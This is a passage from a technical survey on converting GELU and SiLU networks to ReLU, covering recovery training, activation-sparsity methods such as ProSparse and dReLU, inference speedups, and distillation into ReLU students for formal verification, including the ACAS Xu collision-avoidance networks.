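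The GELU networks weren't trained for an extra epoch as a control, so the fully connected network's tiny gain could come from longer training. Its five-point lead over the version trained with ReLU from the start is probably too large to explain that way. At least for this network, training with GELU and converting afterwards worked much better.

Shvetsov and colleagues therefore recommend conversion over training with ReLU from scratch, but their evidence supports this for only two of the three architectures. Someone who needs a ReLU ResNet and has the resources to train it from scratch should probably do so.

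### How much training recovery needs

Mirzadeh and colleagues tracked average zero-shot accuracy over the 30 billion tokens of stage 1 and found that the models regained most of the lost accuracy early in the run. The last point or so is slower to recover. They expect further training to narrow the remaining gap, but they did not extend the runs to test this.

They base this expectation on the four 1.3-billion-parameter models that they trained from scratch with different activations, which performed similarly after 100 billion tokens. They argue that where a smooth activation was slightly ahead, slightly longer training could let ReLU catch up. If the activation makes no lasting difference, a converted model should eventually catch up too.

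Later comparisons make this less certain. In *Stochastic activations*, models trained from scratch with ReLU had a higher validation loss than those trained with SiLU, by 0.039 at 1.5 billion parameters and 0.069 at 3 billion. *Training nGPT* (2026) compares SwiGLU with squared ReLU in a normalised transformer at sizes up to 30 billion parameters, and the gap in training loss grew to 1%. Switching to squared ReLU also removes the gate and squares the output, so this gap doesn't measure how much plain ReLU would raise the loss. But neither result suggests that the choice of activation stops mattering as models grow.

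A converted model can still outperform one trained with ReLU throughout, since it did most of its learning with a smooth activation. For example, the best models in *Stochastic activations* trained with the random mixture of SiLU and ReLU, with SiLU's probability lowered to 0.3, then switched to pure ReLU for the last 5% of training.

| Validation loss | 1.5 billion parameters | 3 billion parameters |
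|---|---|---|
| SiLU throughout | 2.122 | 1.974 |
| ReLU throughout | 2.161 | 2.043 |
| Random mixture, then ReLU | 2.138 | 1.992 |

Switching to ReLU late in training closes 59% of the gap in loss between ReLU and SiLU in the smaller model and 74% in the larger one. The remaining gaps are 0.016 and 0.018, less than 1% of the loss in each case. This comparison is fairer than most because the switch happens within a single training run. Each model sees the same number of tokens from the same data mixture, so neither extra training nor a change of data can account for the difference.

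The timing of the switch may also help. With 5% of training left, the learning rate was one-sixtieth of its peak and still falling, so the model adapted to ReLU during the phase when training normally settles. A developer who converts a published model has to choose a new schedule. According to the paper, a late switch also has to be combined with the random mixture to give good ReLU models. Most people have to convert plain SiLU models, which haven't been prepared this way.

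The amounts of training in these language-model experiments are similar as shares of pretraining: 4% for BERT-Large, 3% for Llama in stage 1, and 5% for the late switch. The token counts differ widely. The late switch used about 2.4 billion tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 4 billion for the larger one, while Llama received 30 billion.

If recovery takes a fixed share of pretraining, a current model that saw 15 trillion tokens would need 450 billion at 3%. If 30 billion tokens are enough however long the model was pretrained, it would need only a fifteenth of that. The experiments don't show which is true, because none of them varied the length of pretraining and then measured how much fine-tuning the converted model needed. The matching percentages may only reflect how much fine-tuning the researchers thought they could run.

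### What the accuracy tests leave out

The nine zero-shot tests cover science questions, common sense, reading and factual recall. In most of them, as in MMLU, a model only has to give the correct option a higher probability than a few alternatives. None of the scores above measures coding, long chains of reasoning or instruction following.

Long answers could be more sensitive to conversion because errors accumulate. Suppose a solution takes 50 steps and every step has to be right. A model that gets each step right 99% of the time, independently of the others, completes 61% of solutions. If conversion lowers per-step accuracy to 98.5%, the model completes only 47%. These numbers are invented, and real models can notice and correct mistakes, but a loss of half a percentage point on short questions could become a large loss on long ones in the same way.

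*Stochastic activations* evaluates its models on code generation and grade-school mathematics. But these models have at most 3 billion parameters and were trained on at most 80 billion tokens, so the results are weak evidence about models that solve long problems reliably.

Instruction tuning also makes conversion harder. Developers train a chat model on web text first, then on examples of helpful answers, and often with reinforcement learning after that. Stage 1 uses only web text, so applying it to a finished chat model might restore general language ability but weaken the effects of the later training, including the model's refusal of dangerous requests. Converting the base model and then repeating the later steps would be safer but would take more training. The experiments on Llama 7B and Falcon 7B don't test either approach, because both were base models.

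Networks with equal accuracy can also behave differently. The original MaxViT-Tiny classifies 70.30% of images correctly and the converted one 70.15%. With those accuracies, the two could differ in correctness on as few as 0.15% of images, or on almost 60% if they made their mistakes on different images. The true figure is surely much nearer the low end, since the converted network started from the original's weights, but average accuracy can't establish it.

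Differences in behavior between the converted network and the original hardly matter for speed, as long as the converted network is good enough to use, but they matter a great deal for verification. A proof about the converted network applies only to that network, and a single input on which the original behaves differently can make the property false for the original. Anyone who relies on the proof has to deploy the converted network or separately bound the difference between the two. The tests in these papers don't provide such a bound, because they compare overall scores and not the answers to individual questions.

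### The position in 2026

Later work often treats the 2023 result as settled. *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware* (Richter, Lin and colleagues, 2026) states that language models can switch back to ReLU with minimal loss, and that TurboSparse, which puts a second ReLU on the up projection, recovered most of the original performance through continued pretraining.

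Richter and colleagues use a different method, even though ReLU would suit their hardware well. Neuromorphic chips such as Intel's Loihi 2 do work only when a value is non-zero, so every zero saves computation and communication. Their method places a threshold function before each matrix multiplication. The function outputs zero for inputs between −Δ and Δ and moves all other inputs towards zero by Δ, which the model learns separately for each matrix.

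Unlike ReLU, soft thresholding keeps large negative values, which the paper describes as vital to a language model's performance. It cut multiplications by up to 76% with negligible loss. An exact ReLU verifier could represent the function, since it equals ReLU(x − Δ) − ReLU(−x − Δ). But the result provides little evidence about replacing SiLU or GELU, because the threshold was added to the network and did not replace its activation.

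*A Composite Activation Function for Learning Stable Binary Representations* (2026) starts from the pretrained weights of two more recent models, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-3.5-9B, and replaces their activation with a step function instead of ReLU. This is a harsher change than ReLU because a step function outputs only two values, so its output doesn't depend on how large a positive input is. A step function also has no useful slope for training, so one version of the method trains with a composite function and switches to the step at inference. The other version uses the step throughout, with an artificial slope in the backward pass.

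The stand-in gave more stable results. Both versions used low-rank adaptation, which trains a small set of added weights and takes far less compute than the full recipe of Mirzadeh and colleagues. However, the models trained separately on each common-sense test before taking it, so their success shows that a modified Qwen model can still learn a narrow task, but not that it keeps its other abilities.

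Some developers avoid conversion by choosing a sparse activation before pretraining. *Training nGPT* used squared ReLU because the Nemotron-3 architecture does, and found SwiGLU up to 5% slower to run. Squared ReLU produces the exact zeros that fast inference needs, without fine-tuning to recover performance lost in conversion. But an exact ReLU verifier can't handle the resulting network, because squared ReLU is curved for every positive input.

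The evidence that large language models recover nearly all their performance therefore still comes mainly from two base models from 2023. A convincing update would require converting a current model to ReLU, fine-tuning an unconverted copy on the same tokens, and comparing the two on code and long mathematical problems.

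## Methods that make the converted model sparser

Replacing SiLU with ReLU made 62% of the inputs to Llama 7B's down projection zero, while the converted Falcon 7B reached 94%. ReluLLaMA, a publicly released conversion of Llama 2, does little better than the converted Llama, with 67% zeros at 7 billion parameters and 72% at 13 billion. At 62% zeros, the arithmetic in a gated layer falls by a factor of only 1.7, compared with 2.5 at 90%.

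### Why Llama keeps more neurons active

A gated layer passes the vector ReLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux to the down projection. An entry of this vector is zero if either factor is zero. The up vector Ux has no activation function, so its entries are almost never exactly zero, and the gate has to produce almost all the zeros. In *Turbo Sparse*, Song, Xie and colleagues (2024) plotted the two factors separately for Llama 2 and ReluLLaMA. Conversion had set the negative gate values to zero but had not changed the distribution of the up values, many of which were negative.

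This explains where the zeros come from, but not why there are so few. Gating doesn't limit the share of zeros to about 65%. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, a gated ReLU model with 1.5 billion parameters, trained from scratch with no pressure towards sparsity, used an average of 911 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer, which means 84% were zero. (The paper describes this as "more than 20% sparsity", far less than its own count implies.) Llama's low share therefore probably comes from its training with SiLU, which did little to push gate values below zero.

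### Shifted ReLU

Because pre-activations stay stable during fine-tuning, Mirzadeh and colleagues proposed shifted ReLU, max(0, x − b), which turns off every neuron whose pre-activation is below a positive constant b. They report up to 90% zeros with performance similar to plain ReLU. The initial error is larger than with plain ReLU because the shift also lowers the output by b for every pre-activation above the threshold. At x = 3, SiLU gives 2.86 and ReLU gives 3, but shifted ReLU with b = 1 gives 2.

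Later attempts increased sparsity much less. *Turbo Sparse* lists 71% zeros for a shifted-ReLU Llama. Song, Han and colleagues (2024), in *ProSparse*, measured 70% and could not replicate the higher figures. But they used a shift of b = 0.1, which they had tuned for accuracy, so their result is weak evidence about a shift of 1. Their tuning does suggest that larger shifts hurt accuracy more in their setup.

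### ProSparse

ProSparse changes the training loss so that the model itself moves more neurons to zero. It first swaps in ReLU and trains normally for a while. It then minimises

prediction loss + λ·Σ|hᵢ|

where the hᵢ are the entries of ReLU(Gx) ⊙ Ux in every layer. This is an L1 penalty. While a neuron is active, the penalty's gradient with respect to its gate pre-activation is λ|uᵢ|, where uᵢ is the neuron's up value. The gradient doesn't weaken as the gate output shrinks, so it can push the pre-activation all the way to zero. A neuron stays on only for inputs where the prediction loss pushes back harder.

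For Llama 2 7B, λ was zero for the first 10.5 billion tokens and 0.005 for the next 2.1 billion. It then rose to 0.05 and later to 0.2, and was held constant for a period after each rise. Each rise followed half a sine wave, changing slowly at both ends to give the activations time to adapt. The last step raised the threshold, so that outputs below a small positive t became zero and larger ones kept their full value. This increased the share of zeros from 88.1% to 89.3% with no loss of accuracy.

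The run used 34.6 billion tokens and took about ten days on eight Nvidia A100 processors. Song and colleagues also trained the simpler conversions on the same data, which gives a much better comparison than the original model alone. The scores are averages over seven groups of tests, including code, mathematics and reading.

| Llama 2 7B version | Further training | Zeros | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|
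| Original, SiLU | none | – | 37.96 |
| Plain ReLU | 34.6 billion tokens | 66.0% | 41.40 |
| Shifted ReLU, b = 0.1 | 34.6 billion tokens | 69.6% | 41.33 |
| ProSparse | 34.6 billion tokens | 89.3% | 38.46 |
| Plain ReLU | 89.1 billion tokens | 64.9% | 41.52 |
| ProSparse | 89.1 billion tokens | 88.3% | 40.67 |

ProSparse matches the original model, as the paper claims. But a plain ReLU model trained on the same tokens as ProSparse beat the original by 3.4 points, so the new data, which included instruction-following examples, evidently raised the scores. Increasing the share of zero activations from 66% to 89% then lowered the score by 2.9 of those points. With more tokens and a slower rise in λ, the drop shrank to 0.85 points.

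Scores on individual tests also changed much more than the average. ProSparse's score on BoolQ fell from 76.0% to 62.5%, while its score on TyDi QA, a question-answering test, rose from 36.8% to 59.8%. The gain on TyDi QA alone adds 1.1 points to the average, more than the model's 0.5-point lead over the original.

The gradual schedule was worth about two points. A constant λ of 0.1 produced 88.6% zeros but a score of only 36.34. The final value of λ mostly determines the sparsity, and for the 7B model Song and colleagues fitted the formula

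zeros in % ≈ 100 − exp(3.49 − 1.76·λ^0.30)

The curve gives a sparsity of 67% at λ = 0, close to that of plain ReLU, and 89% at λ = 0.2. If the curve continues, 95% sparsity would need a λ of about 1.25, six times the strongest penalty in the 7B run.

Much of the sparsity disappears if later instruction tuning omits the penalty. A weaker penalty worked best at that stage for the converted 1-billion-parameter model MiniCPM-1B, which scored 44.7 with λ = 0.01 and 44.3 with λ = 0.05. Anyone who turns a converted base model into a chat model therefore has to tune λ again.

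### dReLU

*Turbo Sparse* puts a second ReLU on the up projection, so that the hidden vector becomes

max(0, Gx) ⊙ max(0, Ux)

Suppose the gate zeroes two thirds of the neurons, as in ReluLLaMA, and half of the remaining up values are negative. The second ReLU would then raise the share of zeros to 83% before any training. (Where both factors are positive, the layer still multiplies them, so dReLU doesn't make it piecewise linear.)

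Using dReLU is a much bigger change than swapping the gate's activation, because the second ReLU sets negative up values of any size to zero. Song and colleagues first checked that a model could learn with dReLU by training two 300-million-parameter models from scratch on 5 billion tokens, one with dReLU and one with SwiGLU. The models reached nearly the same perplexity on held-out text, 28.45 with dReLU and 28.48 with SwiGLU. Keeping only the largest 10% of activations raised perplexity to 29.19 with dReLU and to 112.36 with SwiGLU.

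They then converted Mistral-7B and Mixtral-47B with 150 billion tokens of further training on 64 A800 processors, and fine-tuned both on example answers. Mixtral is a mixture-of-experts model, which divides each feed-forward layer into eight experts and runs two of them for each token. In the converted Mistral, 90% of activations are zero. In Mixtral, 85% are zero within the experts that run, so fewer than 4% of all expert neurons are active for a given token.

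Both models scored higher than the originals, but mostly for reasons unrelated to dReLU. Mistral's score on GSM8K, a test of grade-school mathematics, rose from 40.2% to 50.8%, and the fine-tuning data included a collection of mathematical word problems. Its average on the other five leaderboard tests barely changed, from 66.1% to 66.2%, and its WinoGrande score fell by three points. The models were compared only with the originals, and a SwiGLU Mistral trained on the same 150 billion tokens might have scored even higher, as plain ReLU did in the ProSparse experiments.

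### Training sparse models from the start

Squared ReLU is zero exactly where ReLU is, so squaring creates no new zeros. But it shrinks small positive values, so an inference engine can drop more neurons with little effect. Zhang, Song and colleagues (2024) trained 1.3-billion-parameter models with four activations on 100 billion tokens each in *ReLU² Wins*. They ranked neurons by the size of their contribution to the layer's output and removed the smallest. With squared ReLU, removing close to 90% of neurons lowered performance by less than 0.1%.

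The error is the norm of the removed contributions divided by the norm of the whole output. Accuracy started to fall for all four activations once this ratio passed about 0.2. Squared ReLU reached 0.2 at 95% sparsity, where the ratio for ReLU and ReGLU was nearly twice as high. ReLU without a gate performed worst throughout training, while ReGLU and squared ReLU finished close to SwiGLU.

The sparsity also seems steady across inputs. *BitSparse* tested Nemotron-H on 256 batches of text, and the share of zeros never fell more than one percentage point below its 92.7% average. In a much smaller squared-ReLU model, the share rose quickly from about 50% to 82% during training.

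*Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* reaches much higher sparsity with an L1 penalty, which is a constant times the average absolute value of the hidden entries. With the recommended constant, the 1.5-billion-parameter model used on average fewer than 30 of the 5,632 neurons in each layer, so over 99% of the hidden entries were zero. Its mean accuracy on seven tasks was 46.2%, compared with 46.4% for the unpenalised model. At 2 billion parameters, mean accuracy was 48.8% with the penalty and 49.1% without it.

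Converted models are much less sparse. ProSparse leaves about one neuron in nine active, whereas the penalised model uses about one in 190. Part of the reason may be that a model trained this way from the start never learns to rely on many neurons at once. But the penalised models were trained on at most 40 billion tokens, and a model trained on trillions might need more of its neurons.

### The accuracy cliff

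High sparsity is not harmless in every network. Shvetsov and colleagues varied the share of zeros in small fully connected, convolutional and transformer networks, which gave them 79 combinations of model and sparsity. For ReLU networks they shifted the pre-activations by a chosen percentile, so that a fixed share fell below zero. For GELU networks they kept the largest activations and zeroed the rest. After scaling each result by the best one for that architecture and method, they fitted

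performance ≈ 0.978 − 0.635·s^16.72

where s is the share of zeros. They put the start of the sharp decline at about 70%. The fitted curve is still fairly flat there, with a loss of 0.2 points at 70% and 1.5 at 80%, but the loss grows to 11 points at 90% and 27 at 95%.

Yet their own small transformer, GPT-nano, reaches almost 90% zeros naturally, and the converted language models work well at 90%. Skip connections, which every transformer layer has, probably explain part of this. Shvetsov and colleagues found that these connections make networks more robust to sparsity. A skip connection carries the layer's input around the feed-forward part and adds it to that part's output, so a zeroed neuron removes its own contribution without blocking the input.

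The percentages also cover less of a transformer, since Shvetsov and colleagues count zeros only after activation functions, which leaves out attention. An L1 penalty also lets sparsity vary between tokens. In *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models*, the token that activated the most neurons in a layer often activated more than ten times the layer's average. A model that can use more neurons where they are needed should tolerate higher average sparsity than one with a fixed quota. None of the work described here tests these explanations separately.

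### From zeros to speed

When a language model generates text for one user, the processor reads nearly all the model's weights from memory for every token and uses each once. Reading them usually takes longer than the arithmetic, so zero activations help mainly by letting the processor skip reading the matching weights.

Some systems use a predictor to avoid computing the whole gate projection just to find the zeros. The predictor is a small two-layer network that predicts from the layer's input which neurons will be active. Zhang and colleagues used predictors about 6% of the size of the feed-forward layer. Predictors miss some active neurons and mark some inactive ones as active. For the 7B ProSparse model without the raised threshold, the predictors identified 93% of the active neurons and marked 75% of all neurons as skippable, although 88% were actually zero. Skipping active neurons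 changes the output, so the system no longer reproduces the converted model exactly.

*Turbo Sparse* compares the speed of its converted models on PowerInfer, an engine that uses predictors, with the speed of the original models on llama.cpp, a common engine that doesn't exploit zeros. The phone tests used PowerInfer-2, a later version of PowerInfer.

| Model and hardware | Original, tokens per second | Converted, tokens per second | Speedup |
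|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, desktop, main processor only | 4.78 | 9.94 | 2.1× |
| Mistral-7B, desktop with RTX 2080 Ti | 7.64 | 35.5 | 4.6× |
| Mixtral-47B, desktop with RTX 2080 Ti | 6.63 | 22.24 | 3.4× |
| Mixtral-47B, laptop with RTX 4090 | 13.1 | 33.12 | 2.5× |
| Mixtral-47B, OnePlus 12 phone | 0.5 | 11.1 | 22× |

These speedups come from both the model and the engine. The biggest ones also occur where the model doesn't fit in fast memory. Mistral-7B takes about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per weight, and the RTX 2080 Ti has 11. Mixtral at 4 bits takes about as much memory as the phone has, so the original model probably had to keep fetching weights from storage.

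*ProSparse* shows more clearly how much the extra sparsity contributes to speed. Llama 2 7B ran at 3.67 tokens per second on llama.cpp, while on PowerInfer ReluLLaMA ran at 11.37 and the ProSparse model at 16.30. Plain conversion and the change of engine together therefore made inference 3.1 times faster, and increasing the share of zero activations from 67% to 88% made it another 1.4 times faster.

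Exact methods skip only true zeros and need no predictor, but they gain less speed. At 89% zeros, the GPU programs (kernels) that accompany ProSparse ran the up projection 2.0 times as fast and the down projection 1.5 times as fast. Both would have run about nine times as fast if the time had fallen in proportion to the number of weights read. If the gate projection takes as long as the up projection originally did, the whole feed-forward layer runs only about 1.4 times as fast.

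### Why larger batches gain less

A server usually processes many tokens together. Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025) explain in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference* that each projection multiplies a matrix by a vector for one token, and multiplies two matrices for a batch. With a batch, the processor can read each weight once and use it for every token. It can skip reading a neuron's weights only if that neuron is off for all the tokens.

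If each neuron is active for 10% of tokens, independently, then a batch of 8 tokens leaves 43% of the neurons unused and a batch of 32 leaves only 3%. Real tokens share more active neurons than this, so the unused share falls more slowly as the batch grows, but it still falls. In a layer of the squared-ReLU model where 7% of neurons were active, Zhang and colleagues found that about 30% of those neurons had also been active for the previous token.

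Large batches also make arithmetic the bottleneck, and graphics processors do dense matrix arithmetic far faster than irregular, sparse work. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* therefore packs the non-zero gate outputs into small tiles while the gate projection is still running. A second kernel then combines the up and down projections and computes only the entries it needs. On H100 processors, batched forward passes ran 17% faster for the 0.5-billion-parameter model and 20.5% faster for the 2-billion-parameter one. These gains required over 99% zeros, whereas 90% was enough to double or quadruple the speed for a single user. Tasou and colleagues wrote in December 2025 that the potential of sparsity in production systems "remains largely untapped".

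### Thresholding without retraining

Models without ReLU can also have many unimportant activations. When Zhang and colleagues removed the 70% of neurons with the smallest contributions from an unconverted Llama 2 7B, performance fell by only about 1%. They identified those neurons after computing them, so the test didn't reduce computation.

TEAL reduces computation in practice by setting an activation x to zero unless |x| exceeds a threshold. It applies this rule to the input of each weight matrix, including those in attention, and leaves the weights unchanged. RoShift, by Song and colleagues, also recentres SiLU outputs and rotates the activations to concentrate the important information in fewer entries. The table gives average accuracy over 11 tests and five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The percentages are the shares of multiplications removed from the transformer layers.

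| Multiplications removed | TEAL | RoShift |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64.1% | 64.1% |
| 40% | 62.6% | 62.9% |
| 50% | 60.9% | 62.5% |
| 60% | 57.4% | 60.7% |

At 50% sparsity, RoShift generated text for a single user 1.5 to 1.7 times as fast on an RTX 5090 graphics card and 1.6 to 1.7 times as fast on a Jetson AGX Orin, a small computer for robots and other devices. These tests used the same sparsity in every layer, which makes the model slightly less accurate than the tuned version in the table. The added matrices raised peak memory use by 29% for Llama 3.1 8B.

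A little training can recover some of the quality lost to thresholding. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Resting Neurons, Active Insights*, add a constant vector to the thresholded activations and train only those constants to match the original model's predictions. The constants then become biases, much like the correction for the average shift in a ReLU swap. At 50% sparsity, Llama 3 8B's perplexity rose from 6.75 to 8.34 with TEAL alone and to 7.83 with the constants. At 60%, it rose to 11.62 with TEAL alone and 9.63 with the constants, so quality still falls quickly as sparsity increases.

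These percentages are not comparable with ReLU's. In Llama 2 7B, the feed-forward matrices hold about two thirds of each layer's weights, and an exact method has to compute the gate projection in full, so ProSparse's 89% zeros remove only about 40% of the layer's multiplications. RoShift removes 40% from the same model without retraining and loses 1.1 points of accuracy. ProSparse trained on 89 billion tokens and lost 0.85 points against plain ReLU. The accuracy losses are similar, though the tests differ.

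Someone who wants a moderately faster model therefore has little reason to convert it. Conversion is more attractive when a predictor can also skip most of the gate projection, or when the goal is to remove well over half of the computation. Thresholding can't replace conversion for anyone who needs an exact ReLU verifier, because every activation above the threshold still passes through SiLU or GELU.

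## Distilling a smooth teacher into a smaller ReLU student

Replacing the activation in place keeps every neuron, so a network that was too large for an exact verifier is still too large after conversion. Distillation can shrink the network and change its activation at the same time, because the student can have different layers and weights from the teacher. But the student usually starts from random weights, whereas a converted network keeps nearly everything the original learned.

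### The training procedure

The developer first chooses the student's architecture. Its outputs must match the teacher's, and it can use only layers that the intended verifier supports. A larger student can imitate the teacher more closely but takes longer to verify.

The developer also chooses the training inputs, which don't need labels because the teacher's output serves as the target. These inputs usually come from the teacher's training set. For a controller with only a few input variables, the developer can instead sample the whole input range evenly, including situations that rarely occur in practice.

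Training then runs both networks on each batch, measures how far apart their outputs are, and updates only the student. If the output is a quantity such as a steering angle, the usual loss is the squared difference. For a classifier, the teacher's scores contain more information than its chosen label, since they also rank the wrong answers. The standard loss, which Hinton, Vinyals and Dean introduced in 2015, brings this ranking out by dividing the scores zᵢ by a temperature T before turning them into probabilities:

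pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

Suppose the teacher gives three classes the scores 6, 3 and 0. At T = 1 the probabilities are 95.0%, 4.7% and 0.2%, and the student learns little about the two unlikely classes. At T = 3 they are 66.5%, 24.5% and 9.0%. The full loss is

α·T²·KL + (1 − α)·CE

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the teacher's and the student's softened probabilities, CE is the student's ordinary cross-entropy loss on the true label, and α sets the balance. The factor T² keeps the first term from fading as T rises. Its gradient shrinks by a factor of T because of the division, and by roughly another factor of T because the softened probabilities lie closer together.

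An optional loss term trains a hidden layer of the student to match one in the teacher. The two layers usually have different widths, so training also fits a linear map between them, which is discarded at the end. With a bias, this map can convert the student's nonnegative ReLU outputs to match GELU outputs, which are sometimes negative.

Training stops when the gap between student and teacher on held-out inputs falls below a chosen threshold, or when the allotted time runs out. The developer then keeps the checkpoint with the smallest gap.

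### R4V

Shriver and colleagues built a tool called R4V, short for "refactoring for verification", that derives the student's architecture from the teacher's. It has three operators:

- **Drop** removes layers and adjusts the shapes of those that follow.
- **Scale** multiplies the number of neurons in a layer by a factor, rounding down. Applied to the input layer, it shrinks the image.
- **Linearize** removes the skip connection from a residual block and leaves a plain chain of layers. (Despite the name, the activations stay.)

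The R4V evaluation used two networks. DAVE-2 steers a car from camera images and has 82,669 neurons. DroNet guides a drone by outputting a steering angle and a probability of collision, and has over 475,000 neurons. Distillation took about 11 hours per student on average.

Each property allowed every pixel value in a test image to change by up to 2. Steering properties required the angle to stay within 10 degrees of a target. DroNet also predicts collisions, and the properties for that output required the prediction to stay correct. DAVE-2 had 10 properties and DroNet had 20.

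Shriver and colleagues used R4V partly to make networks compatible with verifiers that didn't support them. DAVE-2 has five convolutional layers, which Reluplex doesn't accept, so they removed all five. Reluplex then proved all ten properties in less than a minute each, but the student's mean squared error relative to the teacher was 0.062, which is large for this task.

For DroNet, they removed most of the layers and linearized the one remaining residual block so that the verifier ERAN could read the network. ERAN returned "true" for eight properties and "false" for 12, taking around ten minutes for each. A "false" verdict doesn't prove a violation, because ERAN computes outer bounds on the output, and these can extend past the allowed range even when the output itself does not.

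R4V also helped when a verifier could process the original network but could not verify or falsify its properties. On the original DAVE-2, the verifier Neurify averaged 5.6 hours per property and returned "unknown" for all ten. It crashed on some attempts, so these figures come from the best of up to five tries. Shriver and colleagues then created a student by dropping three convolutional and two fully connected layers, which left roughly 72,800 neurons, judging by the sizes they list for other students. Neurify proved all ten properties of this student, in about 41 minutes each.

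DroNet went much less well. Planet couldn't settle any of the original's 20 properties within 24 hours. The student lost most of its layers, and its input shrank from 200 by 200 pixels to 10 by 10. Even so, Planet proved only one property, in 19 minutes, and disproved two. The other 17 still ran out of time or memory. (These counts come from the results table. The paper's running text speaks of ten properties, and gives 16.5 hours as the average time for a disproof where the table gives 12.6.)

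The smaller input also changes the property being proved, which now concerns 100 pixel values instead of 40,000. If the deployed system shrinks each full-size image by averaging blocks of pixels, the proof still covers the full-size image and applies to the shrinking step and the student together, because changing every pixel by at most 2 changes each average by at most 2.

### Searching for an accurate and verifiable student

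Shriver and colleagues also searched for a DAVE-2 student that had a squared error below 0.01 and whose properties Neurify could each settle in under three hours. They varied how many layers they dropped, trying smaller or larger students depending on which requirement failed.

| Change to DAVE-2 | Neurons | Squared error | Neurify on the ten properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82,669 | 0 | 10 unknown, over 3 hours each |
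| All but one layer dropped | 11 | 0.062 | 10 proved, in seconds |
| Four convolutional layers dropped | 56,621 | 0.008 | 10 proved, under 3 hours each |
| Four fully connected layers dropped | 81,345 | 0.008 | could not process the network |
| Two convolutional layers dropped | 77,933 | 0.005 | 6 proved, 3 unknown, 1 timed out |
| Two fully connected layers dropped | 81,405 | 0.003 | 10 proved, just under 3 hours each |

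If the angles are in radians, as in the public driving data behind DAVE-2, an error of 0.003 corresponds to a typical deviation of about 3 degrees, 0.008 to 5 degrees, and 0.062 to 14 degrees.

Neurify took only 30 seconds per property on another student, with 161 neurons, but that student had an error of 0.062. A student with 11 neurons did equally well, which suggests that both had learned little more than an average steering angle. Such a network easily satisfies a property that requires a steady angle near straight ahead, so the quick proofs have little value.

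The student that ended the search has only 1.5% fewer neurons than the original, yet Neurify returned ten proofs for it after returning ten "unknown" answers for the original. The smaller number of neurons can't fully explain this improvement. The two dropped layers were fully connected, so each of their neurons combined every output of the previous layer, which probably loosened the verifier's bounds. Retraining may also have helped. Distilling DAVE-2 into a student with the same architecture would separate the effect of retraining from that of removing the layers.

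Three of the 16 students that Shriver and colleagues tried met both requirements. The search can therefore succeed, but each candidate must be trained and verified separately.

### Were the teachers smooth?

The teachers, DAVE-2 and DroNet, must already have used ReLU in their hidden layers, because Neurify and Planet accepted the original networks and handle only ReLU activations (Planet also handles max-pooling). The gains came from changing the size and the layer types. R4V is good evidence that distillation can make a network verifiable, but it does not measure the effect of replacing a teacher's GELU or SiLU with ReLU in the student.

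The procedure would run unchanged on a smooth teacher because the loss uses only outputs. It is less clear how large the ReLU student must be. Copying the teacher neuron by neuron would make the student larger than the teacher. Joining points on the GELU curve at spacing h with straight lines gives an error of at most about 0.1h², because the error is at most h²/8 times the maximum second derivative, which is below 0.8 for GELU. With a spacing of 0.5 between −4 and 4, the error is at most 0.025, compared with 0.170 for a single ReLU, but replacing each GELU neuron takes about 17 ReLUs.

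A smaller student therefore depends on the teacher's overall function being simpler than it looks from the individual neurons. That is often realistic for a controller with a few inputs. The competition's quadrotor benchmark is an example, though its smooth target is a set of equations, not a trained network.

### Collision-avoidance tables

The most heavily studied student networks learned from a table of scores for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The table scores five options in each situation: "clear of conflict", or a weak or strong turn to either side. The version that Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018) compressed in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* covers 120 million situations and takes over 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers. Their ReLU networks take 2.4 megabytes.

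Plain squared error was a poor loss because the two best options often have nearly equal scores, so a small error can swap them. Where the table's best option was a turn, a network trained with squared error chose the same option only 72–74% of the time. Julian and colleagues then increased the penalty whenever the network scored the best option too low or another option too high, and agreement on turns rose to 90–94%. A student of a smooth controller with discrete actions would have the same problem, and a similar loss should help.

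One large network gave different advice from the lookup table in 2% of situations but took 50 times as long to evaluate as a table lookup. Julian and colleagues replaced it with 45 small networks, one for each combination of previous advice and time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has about 11,000 parameters and trains in two hours. In simulation, the small networks at first had 1.85 near-collisions per 10,000 encounters, compared with 1.47 for the table. After the researchers removed a discontinuity from the training scores and adjusted the loss, the rate fell to 1.45.

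The 45 networks that Katz and colleagues verified are of this kind. One property limits the score of "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is distant and much slower. Reluplex proved it for 41 networks, in an average of 2.7 hours each, and timed out on the other four. Two properties forbid "clear of conflict" when the other aircraft is directly ahead. Reluplex proved both for all 42 networks tested, in about 11 and 5 minutes per network. But one property of a single network took 50 hours and another timed out, so even a network with 300 neurons can be too large to verify if the input region is large.

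Some of these networks may be poor copies of the system's lookup tables. Boniol, Brunel and colleagues (2026), in *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams*, compared five of them with the tables at every relevant grid point. The networks matched the tables at 92–99% of the points where the correct output is "clear of conflict", but at only 57–70% of those where it is a turn. An average over all points would obscure the poor match on turns, because most of the table entries are "clear of conflict".

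These figures are much worse than the 90–94% from 2018, perhaps partly because the networks learned from a different version of the table. The tables Boniol and colleagues used hold about 450 million situations in total, nearly four times as many as the earlier one. They avoid the networks' errors by encoding the tables exactly in binary decision diagrams, a compact format for yes-or-no functions. That works for a finite table, but a smooth network has no finite list of inputs to encode.

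A developer can create such a list by rounding. *Verifying Low-dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization* (2021) rounds every input to a grid before it enters the network, so verification only requires running the network on every grid point. Bak and Tran (2022) use a related method in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe* and note that it works for any architecture or layer type. A smooth network with five inputs may therefore not need a ReLU student if the deployed system does the same rounding.

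Bak and Tran also found a more basic problem. When they simulated the networks together with the aircraft, there were collisions even with perfect sensors, an immediate response to every command and an intruder flying straight. Katz and colleagues proved properties of single outputs, and a network can satisfy these while its successive commands still lead to a collision. The original table might have the same flaw. However, *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) trained networks on two open-source tables inspired by early versions of the real systems, and proved both safe, taking the aircraft's motion into account.

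### Controllers and learned policies

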